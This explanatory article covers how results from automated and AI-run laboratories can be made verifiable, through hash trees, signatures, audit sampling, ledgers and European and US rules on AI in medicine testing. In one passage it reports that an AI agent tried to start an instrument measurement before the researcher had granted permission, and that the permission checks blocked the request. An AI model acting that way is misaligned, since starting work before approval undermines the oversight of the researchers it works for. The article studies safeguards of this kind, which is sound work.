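A laboratory with four records hashes each one to get the codes a, b, c and d. It then hashes a and b together to get e, hashes c and d together to get f, and hashes e and f together to get a single code called the root, which it deposits with an outsider. To prove that the third record was in the set, the laboratory gives a reviewer that record and the codes d and e. The reviewer hashes the record to get c, hashes c and d together to get f, hashes e and f together, and checks that the result matches the root the outsider holds.

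Doubling the number of records adds only one code to the proof. Since 15 codes are enough for 32,768 records and 16 for 65,536, proving one record out of 36,000 takes about 16 codes, or roughly half a kilobyte at 32 bytes each.

Short records need extra protection. If a record contained only an absorbance between 0.000 and 0.999, a competitor who received its code could hash all thousand possibilities and see which one matched. The usual precaution is to add a long random number to each record before hashing and to reveal that number only with the record.

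### Signatures, timestamps and hardware

A digital signature shows who vouched for a record. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A laboratory's signature shows that the file came from the laboratory, but the laboratory can also sign a false file.

Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, therefore argue that an independent service should hold the key. They ask readers to pick the real table of results from two plausible ones, both of which are invented. Their system, K-Veritas, monitors a computation as it runs and signs the results without seeing the underlying data. It also registers every run it monitors, including failures, so a paper's readers can learn how many of these runs its authors left out. The system cannot detect runs made outside it. A biology laboratory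 has a small advantage here, because each unrecorded run uses up plates, tips and reagents, and a stock count might reveal this.

To timestamp a record, an outside authority signs its hash together with the current time, which proves that the record existed by then. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of how language models write code, combines several of these tools. The researchers sealed their plan with a timestamp, then assigned the experimental conditions using a public random number from a beacon run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Because the beacon published the number after they had sealed the plan, the researchers could not have known the assignments when they wrote it.

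Hardware attestation uses a key built into a processor. The chip runs a program in a protected area that even the computer's administrator can't read or alter, and uses the key to sign a report that identifies the program. A customer could use the report to check that the agreed version of the cell-counting software had processed her images. She would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes. *SensorGuard-RV* (2026) reviews designs that move this protection closer to the sensor, including one that signs measurements so that a remote recipient can verify them. A laboratory balance built this way could sign each weight before sending it to the operator's computer.

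### OpenSDL: a ledger that is mostly a design

*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes OpenSDL, control software for self-driving laboratories. Its event ledger would record every step between an AI's idea and a device's response. For the transfer into H7, the AI's request would be a "proposal" event and the safety check's decision a "gate" event. The command sent to the robot would be a "dispatch", the robot's reply an "acknowledge" and the end of the transfer a "complete". A sixth type, "compensate", covers attempts to undo or repair a step.

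For each event, the ledger would list the events that led to it. An investigator could then tell a bad proposal from a good one that the safety check blocked or the device failed to carry out. The ledger would also keep hashes of the raw messages exchanged with each device. It would record how much the devices' clocks differed, because the order in which messages arrive does not always show which event caused which.

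The value of a "complete" event depends on its definition. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a heater's command is complete when the temperature has held steady, which takes a measurement. If a pipetting robot's command were complete as soon as its plunger stopped moving, the robot would still generate a "complete" event with the blocked tip.

Zhang and colleagues say that most of this is untested. They have built a control engine, connections to devices, and a database that stores commands, device events and messages. The six-part ledger is still a proposal, and they have not yet tested whether anyone can reconstruct a whole experiment from the records. They acknowledge that a user with administrator privileges could alter the existing log, so it still needs something like a hash chain with a code stored elsewhere.

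### An agent with limited authority

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) tested their system on a real mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by weight after a mixture has been separated. People prepared a plate with 28 wells to compare ways of making a dye. An AI agent chose the order in which to measure the wells, interpreted the results and decided which measurements to repeat.

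A researcher first approved the agent's goal, method, permitted wells and maximum number of measurements, and separately gave it permission to act. The agent could command the instrument only through software that checked each request against these limits and the instrument's state. During the longest stretch without a message from the researcher, nearly eight and a half hours, the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

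The agent called its software tools 465 times in the main project, and the checks blocked or delayed 12 requests. In one, the agent tried to start a measurement before the researcher had given permission. The other eleven were duplicates or requests for an instrument that was busy. The agent never asked to use an unapproved method, so the trial did not test whether the software would have refused. Nobody tested the emergency stop either.

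The trial also exposed a gap in the approval process. About twenty minutes after approving a limit of 20 measurements, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved plan, so the team wrote the new limit directly into the database. Liu and colleagues disclosed this, and the reason was harmless, but someone could hide a change in the same way. An outsider who held a hash of the approved plan could have detected any later edit. As future work, Liu and colleagues list a single event log that covers preparation, measurements, the agent's choices and human interventions.

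They checked the chemistry separately from the permissions. The vendor's software, working from the same raw data, also ranked potassium permanganate far above the other oxidants. Three chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the dye, and a sample of the dye made for comparison gave the same signals. The agent also flagged two wells as possible failed transfers, which is roughly how it should handle well H7. But each condition had only one well, so the ranking has not been repeated, even in the same laboratory.

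### The two-year roadmap

*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, July 2026) sets out a plan for connecting autonomous laboratories across institutions. It calls for signed records that nobody can alter, verifiable identities for AI agents and hardware attestation, so that one institution can rely on another's computing without controlling it. The laboratory would also check any high-consequence action against measurements that the agent does not control.

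The roadmap adds four milestones, including checks throughout an experiment and a benchmark for reproducibility by the end of the first year, but it demonstrates no working system and leaves the prototypes to future work. Progress on 14 earlier milestones is a reason for caution about the schedule. After one year, the roadmap rates none as fully achieved, six as partly achieved, seven as open and one as redefined.

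In their roadmap, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues use A-Lab as their main cautionary example. They report that Nature has since published a correction in which the Berkeley team redefined "novel" as new to its prediction software, not to science, and removed a compound that had been in the training data. They also distinguish verification, or checking whether a laboratory executed a procedure correctly, from validation, or checking whether the result is physically true.

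### A sealed record can still be false

Cryptography, like an audit trail, protects a record only after it is made. If a robot's log contains an entry for 5 µL of compound dispensed into well H7, the laboratory can hash, sign and timestamp that entry and deposit the root hash with a journal. Every check will pass even if the well never received the compound. Managers at Industrial Bio-Test could have protected their invented blood results in the same way.

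*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a flow-chemistry system in which a technician must certify the layout of the vials before a reaction can begin. This makes a named person responsible for the layout, but the certificate is reliable only if the technician looked carefully. *LAP* (2026), a proposed protocol for connecting AI agents to instruments, records each time a sample passes from one machine to another. The receiving side must confirm that the sample is present before work continues, but the protocol can't enforce these handovers.

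A second, independent sensor makes false entries easier to detect because the two records have to agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot's pressure sensor misses 20 per cent of failed transfers and a camera misses 40 per cent. If their misses are unrelated, together they will miss only 8 per cent of failures. If the camera misses every failure that the pressure sensor misses, adding it catches no more failures. Ideally, the second sensor should therefore work on a different physical principle and send its readings somewhere the robot's operator can't edit them.

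If a laboratory keeps its samples, outsiders can check a result long after the run. If the laboratory had frozen the contents of H7, a chemist could test for the compound and find none. Recounting the cells in the original image would only confirm the misleading result. The laboratory should log each sample's barcode in the sealed record on the day the sample is frozen, and an outsider should choose which samples to test.

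### How many random checks are enough?

The third remedy is to run some experiments again. If the compound in H7 slows growth, repeating the experiment with a proper transfer will show it. Repeating every experiment is impractical, but repeating a random sample can reveal a lot about the whole set.

Suppose a fraction f of the records is false, and a re-run always exposes a false one. The chance that n random checks all miss is:

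(1 − f)ⁿ

If a fraction f of the records is false and an auditor picks n records independently at random, the chance that none of them is false is (1 − f)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, the auditor needs this chance to be 0.05 or less, so n must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − f).

| Share of false records | Random checks needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
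| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Checking 59 randomly chosen records is almost as informative for a set of 36,000 as for a set of 3,600. If all 59 pass, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of the records are false, but well over a thousand of the 36,000 could still be false. If only the winning recipe were false, the 59 checks would find it about one time in 600, so the auditor should always retest the winner as well.

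An operator who knows which records an auditor will inspect can make sure that those are sound, so the laboratory should first deposit the root of a Merkle tree that covers every record. A public random number released afterwards selects the 59 records to inspect, and the laboratory hands over each one with its 16 codes. Finally, someone other than the operator runs the experiments again.

### Honest wells that disagree

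The figures of 59 and 299 apply only if a re-run clearly confirms or contradicts the original result, and in biology it often doesn't. In the GPT-5 study at Ginkgo, copies of the same recipe on a typical plate varied by 17 per cent. The difference between two such copies has a standard deviation of √2 × 17, or about 24 per cent. So even when both results are reported honestly, a re-run will differ from the original by more than 24 per cent about a third of the time, and by more than 47 per cent about one time in twenty.

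If an auditor treated any difference above 47 per cent as suspicious, 59 checks of an honest laboratory would raise about three false alarms. If a laboratory inflated the yield by 30 per cent in 5 per cent of its records, a check would flag an inflated record only about one time in four. The expected number of alarms would rise to about 3.5, so the auditor could hardly tell this laboratory from the honest one. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 59 checks to 5 per cent, the auditor would have to ignore differences of up to about 80 per cent.

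More copies help, provided that the original experiment also had them:

| Copies in the original and in the re-run | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance of flagging a 30% overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 4 | 12% | 70% |
| 16 | 6% | More than 99% |

These chances assume that one in every twenty honest checks raises a false alarm. If the original had only four copies, its average is uncertain by 8.5 per cent, and adding new wells will not remove that uncertainty. The 17 per cent measures variation between copies on the same plate, so a different day, batch of cells or laboratory would add more.

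An auditor can detect inflation across the whole set more easily by averaging the differences. Over 59 single-well comparisons, the average difference has a standard deviation of about 3 per cent, so a 10 per cent inflation of every yield would stand out. A change in calibration between the two runs could produce the same discrepancy, which is a reason to include a standard of known value.

Retesting a retained sample avoids most of this noise because the material is the same. With an instrument that varies by 4 per cent, the difference between two honest measurements of one sample would have a standard deviation of about 6 per cent. A laboratory that can preserve its samples may therefore get a more decisive check by retesting them than by running a new experiment, although only a new experiment can show that the effect recurs.

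### Cost, secrets and custody

Hashing costs almost nothing, and the codes for 36,000 records take up little more than a megabyte. Physical checks cost more, but a spot check inside a large project can still be cheap. Ginkgo's plates each held 78 recipes in four copies, so a random check of 59 recipes would fit on one plate and a check of 299 would need four, out of hundreds in the project. A second laboratory would charge far more because it would have to make its own lysate and learn the method. Keeping frozen samples from every plate for several years also takes space, electricity and staff. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues want benchmarks for autonomous laboratories to report the cost of verification, which would give buyers firmer figures than these estimates.

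Trade secrets limit what a laboratory will show, even with Merkle proofs. Zhang and colleagues suggest several tiers of release, with simulated substitutes and hashes in place of confidential procedures. A hash of a secret protocol can settle a later dispute about which version the laboratory used, but it doesn't let anyone judge the protocol's quality. Anyone who repeats the experiment has to know the protocol, so a company could hire an outside laboratory under a confidentiality agreement, or let an inspector choose the wells and watch the company's own staff repeat them. Using an inspector costs less and reveals less to outsiders, but it tests only repeatability, not reproducibility.

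The remaining choice is who should hold the records. The operator understands them best but may have a reason to change them, as may a customer who publishes the result. A journal, funder or public archive could hold the root code at almost no cost and without learning anything confidential. Having two such holders would protect against one losing the code or colluding with the laboratory.

A root code can't restore a missing file. If the operator deletes the raw images, the journal can prove that certain records once existed but not what they contained. The law requires laboratories to keep records of regulated studies, but not of most of the research in these cases, so someone would have to pay an archive to store a full encrypted copy and agree in advance who may open it. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues consider data ownership a near-term obstacle when public and commercial laboratories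 work together, and they want partners to settle it alongside the technical connections. Signatures that identify a technician also make it easier to blame or pressure that person, so *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* allows pseudonyms. A laboratory could use them too, as long as a trusted third party could identify the signer during an investigation.

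## European and US rules for AI in regulated laboratories

Rules largely determine which records a laboratory must keep when it tests medicines for sale. In Europe it must follow Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP), the code for making medicines, which also covers the tests on each batch before release. Safety studies before a drug's approval fall under Good Laboratory Practice instead. In July 2025, European regulators published drafts of a stricter GMP annex on computers and a new one on AI. The US FDA had issued its own draft on AI that January. As of December 2026, none of the three drafts appears to be final.

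### The European drafts

The 2011 version of the European Commission's *Annex 11*, on computerised systems, is still current. It is guidance on interpreting good manufacturing practice (GMP), but inspectors judge factories by it. Inspectors working with the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted its replacement and a new Annex 22, on AI, jointly with PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates. The Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, now closed, covered both drafts and a revised chapter on documentation.

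Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a consultant's column of 4 November 2026, says Annex 22 was still a draft and had received about 1,300 comments. According to EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026), the inspectors planned to give the Commission final texts of both annexes in the last quarter of 2026. Even if the inspectors met that date, the Commission would still have to publish the texts and decide when they take effect. The updates concern medicines for people. Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers* explains that veterinary medicines have had binding EU regulations, including rules on computerised systems and data integrity, since 16 July 2026.

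Under the 2011 version of *Annex 11*, a company decides from a risk assessment whether a system needs an audit trail. PIC/S's draft revision would require an audit trail in any system where users can change data or settings. Nobody could edit the trail, and someone not involved in the work would have to review it, normally before the company releases the batch.

The draft does not clearly cover AI agents. It requires the audit trail to log "all manual user interactions", so on a literal reading, an agent could change an alarm limit without leaving an entry. The glossary defines an audit trail more broadly, as a record of the events behind any creation, change or deletion, and an inspector might rely on that definition. The draft also requires every user to have a personal account but does not specify whether an AI agent counts as a user. Small wording changes in the final version could fix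 both problems.

The draft's rules on outsourcing would matter to any drug maker that used a cloud laboratory for batch tests. The drug maker would remain fully responsible for the work. Its contract should provide for audits, help during inspections, and an exit plan that keeps the data under its control. The contract should also cover the release of new software versions and give the drug maker a chance to test them first. The same applies to a company that rents an AI model over the internet, since the supplier could otherwise replace the model before the company had tested the new one.

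### What Annex 22 would require

PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers AI in "critical" uses, which it defines as those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A factory's laboratory might, for example, expose culture plates to the air in a sterile filling room and use trained software to decide from photographs whether bacteria have grown.

Before any test, an expert in the process must approve a description of the software's intended use. The description should cover the kinds of plate, the likely microbes, the lighting, and rare cases such as tiny colonies or condensation on the lid. A process expert also sets the pass marks in advance, and these must be at least as high as the performance of the process that the software replaces. The laboratory therefore has to measure how well its technicians spot contamination, which it may never have done.

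Test images must be independent of the images used in training. If a laboratory splits one pool of images into training and test sets, the people who train the model should never have had access to the test set. The laboratory must also record how many times it has used the test images, because a team that tries twenty versions of a model on the same images and keeps the best has in effect used those images for training.

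The draft calls for enough test data for "adequate statistical confidence" but gives no numbers. If technicians catch 95 per cent of contaminated plates, a laboratory could show with 95 per cent confidence that its software does at least as well if the software misses none of 59 contaminated plates, at most one of 93 or at most two of 124. Each subgroup, such as a type of microbe or a particular camera, must also be large enough. Ten subgroups of 59 plates make 590, and software that truly catches 99 per cent of contaminated plates would have only about a 0.3 per cent chance of catching all 590. The laboratory would need larger subgroups, with a few misses allowed in each, or fewer subgroups.

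During testing, the system should record which features of each image led to its classification, for example with a heat map, and a reviewer should check that those features make sense. A heat map could reveal that the software was classifying plates by their barcodes instead of their colonies. It is less useful when a network relies on the wrong feature in the right part of the image, as with the extra stain in the earlier cell-image example.

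The system should also log a confidence score for each classification where applicable. If the score is very low, the laboratory should consider having the software return "undecided", so that a technician can look at the plate. A score is only helpful if it is accurate. Of 1,000 plates classified with 99 per cent confidence, about ten should be wrong, but the draft does not explicitly require laboratories to check this.

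After approval, the laboratory must decide whether to retest whenever the model, the camera or the plates change, and it must monitor whether new images still resemble the test images.

### Human review and its limits

The draft allows a company to test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. The company must then monitor that person's training and consistency, as it would for any manual job, and keep records of the reviews. In some cases the person may have to check every output.

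Even having people review every output may not be enough. Sachin Bhandari, who wrote the Pharmaceutical Online column, advised an unnamed drug company that used an AI tool to propose risk ratings for reports of production problems. The quality team approved every rating, and each seemed reasonable. When Bhandari and the company compared several months of ratings, they found that the tool had rated every problem at one site medium or low, though some should have been high. The tool had been trained on reports from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, so its reports lacked words such as "sterile" that the tool associated with danger. Outsiders cannot check this consultant's account, but the mechanism is plausible. Monitoring the inputs, as Annex 22 would require, could have exposed the mismatch much sooner than reading the ratings one by one.

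### Models that learn or vary

The draft excludes models that keep learning during use and models that can give different outputs for identical inputs. It states that these models, generative AI and language models should not be used in critical applications. When they are used in other work, a qualified person must take responsibility for the output.

A static model is easier to investigate because an inspector can feed it the same image and get the same answer, but this doesn't make its errors rarer. The line between static and learning models is also less clear than the draft implies. The draft defines a static model in one place as one whose parameters are final, and in another as one that does not adapt its performance by incorporating new data. A language model that reads yesterday's results before it plans today's experiment meets the first definition but arguably fails the second.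 GPT-5 worked roughly this way at Ginkgo, and models in many autonomous laboratories would too.

The exclusion drew the strongest objections. GMP Publishing reports that a main theme of the consultation was that the guidance should not categorically prohibit technologies such as language models. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, an industry body, asked regulators to allow learning and generative models in critical uses if companies could justify them (ISPE, 2025). It objected that the draft doesn't define "direct impact" and divides uses only into critical and non-critical, although risk comes in degrees. It recommended a graduated scale like the FDA's. It also thought the draft was too prescriptive about how companies should meet its requirements, and proposed deleting much of the detail on keeping test data separate.

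The objection about degrees of risk is persuasive. A language model that drafts the wording of a report clearly needs different treatment from one that decides whether a batch is sterile, but many uses fall in between. The proposed cuts to the rules on test data would do more harm. Everyone agrees that test data should be independent, and an inspector needs the access logs to verify that they were.

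EMA has responded by reconsidering the exclusion, but it has not published a revised text. It held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 (EMA, *Good manufacturing practice*, 2026) and asked experts how well automatic controls on a model's outputs ("guardrails") can catch invented data or wrong recommendations. It also asked whether there are decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

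Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that dropping the ban would change little, because language models could not meet the other requirements. Their training data are unknown, they make up their explanations afterwards, and their probabilities do not measure whether a statement is true. The problem with training data is easier to deal with than the problem with explanations, because the draft allows a laboratory to collect its test data after training has finished. For example, photographs of plates taken next month can't be in the training data of a model released today.

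### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA's draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products* (January 2025), sets out how a company can show that a model is credible enough for a particular use. It does not exclude any type of model. *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (March 2026), a notice from the law firm Arnold & Porter, still called the guidance a draft, and the FDA does not appear to have finalised it since.

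Suppose a company tests a new drug for chromosome damage. Damaged cells often contain a micronucleus, a small extra nucleus that holds stray DNA, and an AI model classifies each cell in the microscope images as having one or not. The seven steps would go roughly as follows:

1. State the question. Does the drug damage chromosomes in human cells at the doses tested?
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model does and what other evidence the company will have. Here the model scores 2,000 cells at each dose.
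3. Assess the model's risk. This combines its influence, or how much the answer depends on the model rather than on other evidence, with the consequence of a wrong decision.
4. Plan how to show that the output is credible. The plan describes the model, its training data, the independent test images and the measures of performance. The FDA encourages companies to discuss it with the agency early.
5. Carry out the plan.
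6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate. If it isn't, the company can add other evidence, collect more data, introduce controls, change the model, or narrow or abandon the proposed use.

Most of the difference between an easy case and a demanding one comes from step 3. The FDA's draft doesn't set fixed amounts of evidence, so the last column below is only illustrative.

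| Use of the cell counts | Model influence | Consequence of error | Evidence that might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recount every cell; the result only sets doses for the main study | Low | Low | A short description and a small comparison with manual counts |
| Nobody recounts; the result only sets doses | High | Low | A moderate test on independent images |
| People recount every cell; the result helps decide whether volunteers may take the drug | Low | High | The same test, plus evidence that the people count independently of the model |
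| Nobody recounts; the result helps decide whether volunteers may take the drug | High | High | A large test across doses, staining batches and laboratories, with error rates for damaged and normal cells |

Separate error rates for missed and falsely reported micronuclei matter because damaged cells are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 2,000 untreated cells and 40 of 2,000 treated cells have a micronucleus. A difference that large would arise by chance about 1 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the model misses 30 per cent of micronuclei and wrongly reports one in 0.5 per cent of normal cells. It would be right about 99 per cent of the time overall, but it would report micronuclei in about 24 untreated and 38 treated cells. That difference would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time, so by the usual threshold the drug would show no significant damage.

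A highly accurate classifier would not help if the drug never reached the cells, so the study would still need its usual controls and Good Laboratory Practice records.

### Ten joint principles

In January 2026, the FDA and EMA published ten shared principles for AI in drug development. The FDA notice in EIN Presswire's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* lists them, including a risk-based approach, a clear context of use, documented data and management of the model throughout its life. These four fit both agencies' drafts. Infor.pl's *10 zasad dobrych praktyk stosowania AI do tworzenia leków*, a Polish explainer, notes that the principles are a framework and not binding law. They contain no pass marks or sample sizes, and the agencies could agree on them without settling whether a language model may release a batch. In notes from a February meeting with industry,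 EMA (2026) mentions that legal definitions differ between jurisdictions and that both agencies will look for further common ground.

### Which biology the rules reach

Whether these rules apply depends on what a result is for, so the same robot in a cloud laboratory could run both regulated and unregulated tests.

| Stage | Main rules on records | Rules or drafts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery research, academic or commercial | Few beyond contracts, funders' terms and employers' policies | None of those above; the FDA's draft excludes drug discovery |
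| Safety studies for a drug application | Good Laboratory Practice | The FDA's draft |
| Clinical trials and submissions | Clinical trial rules; Part 11 for electronic records in the US | The FDA's draft |
| Manufacturing and batch tests | GMP, including Annex 11 in Europe | Annex 22 in Europe, if it becomes final; the FDA's draft, where the AI supports a regulatory decision |

US manufacturing regulations do not mention AI. Arnold & Porter points out that this does not prohibit companies from using it, but they must justify an AI system as they would any other control.

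Four of the main cases so far fall in the top row: Adam's yeast genes, GPT-5's protein recipes, AutoDNA's message and Claude's enzymes. If a drug maker later used one of GPT-5's recipes to manufacture a medicine, it would have to validate the manufacturing process, but nobody would have to reconstruct the experiments on the hundreds of plates used to develop the recipe.

The EU AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI, also leaves the research stage largely unregulated. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Software like Adam's, which exists only to study yeast, would be exempt. GPT-5 is not, because OpenAI sells it for almost any purpose. As the maker of a general-purpose model, OpenAI has duties under the Act concerning the model's documentation and risks. Those duties do not require a laboratory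 that uses GPT-5 to keep raw images or a list of failed runs, and removing the research exemption would not create such a requirement.

### Should the duties start earlier?

The best argument for extending record-keeping rules to discovery research is that later studies can catch a screen's false positives but not its false negatives. A compound that the screen wrongly reports as working will probably fail in a later study. But if a blocked pipette tip makes a useful compound look inert, as in well H7, the laboratory drops the compound and no regulator sees it. Evidence from early experiments also can't be recovered, because the cells are dead and the operator may have deleted the files. Automated laboratories could meet a basic record-keeping duty cheaply, since their software already produces most of the records.

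Supporters of the present boundary can answer that discovery depends on changing methods quickly. A scientist who had to validate each new analysis before using it would try fewer ideas, and small university groups would find the paperwork much harder than large companies would. An error in discovery usually wastes money and time, while an error in a batch test can injure patients. Applying Annex 22 to discovery as drafted would be especially awkward because it would rule out the language models that plan experiments in many autonomous laboratories. Keeping more records also does not guarantee that they are true, as Industrial Bio-Test's invented tables showed.

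These objections are strong against requiring validation in discovery research, but much weaker against requiring laboratories to keep records. A rule requiring automated laboratories to preserve the raw data, model versions and a list of all runs for any result they publish would not slow the choice of experiments. Storage would still cost money, particularly for images, and the rule would not cover results that a company never publishes, including those for most compounds it wrongly drops.

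### What journals and funders require

For unregulated research, journals and funders set most of the rules. Leading journals do not accept AI systems as authors. Nature's journals require authors to document in the methods section any use of a language model beyond simple copy-editing. Science also requires the full prompt, the tool and its version. The prompt would have been useful in the dispute over Claude's enzymes, but one prompt reveals little about a project in which hundreds of agents wrote instructions to one another.

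Older rules on reproducibility may help more. In its reporting form for the life sciences, Nature asks researchers how they chose the sample size, which data they excluded and whether attempts to repeat the findings succeeded. An honest answer would disclose failed runs. However, editors can rarely verify the answers, and the form does not cover command logs or other evidence that the experiments were run.

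Since January 2023, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, has required researchers to have a plan for managing and sharing data. They must share the data needed to validate and replicate their findings by the time they publish or the grant ends. But the policy's definition of scientific data excludes laboratory notebooks and physical specimens, so it would not require anyone to release an AI agent's notebook entries or a frozen sample. Since September 2025, NIH has also refused applications substantially developed by AI, but this rule does not cover experiments. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on generative AI in research recommend that scientists disclose the tools they used substantially.

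Scientists have to follow a journal's rules only if they submit a paper to it, and a funder's rules only if they accept its money. OpenAI and Ginkgo paid for the GPT-5 study themselves and released it as a preprint, so neither set of rules required them to publish the plate files.
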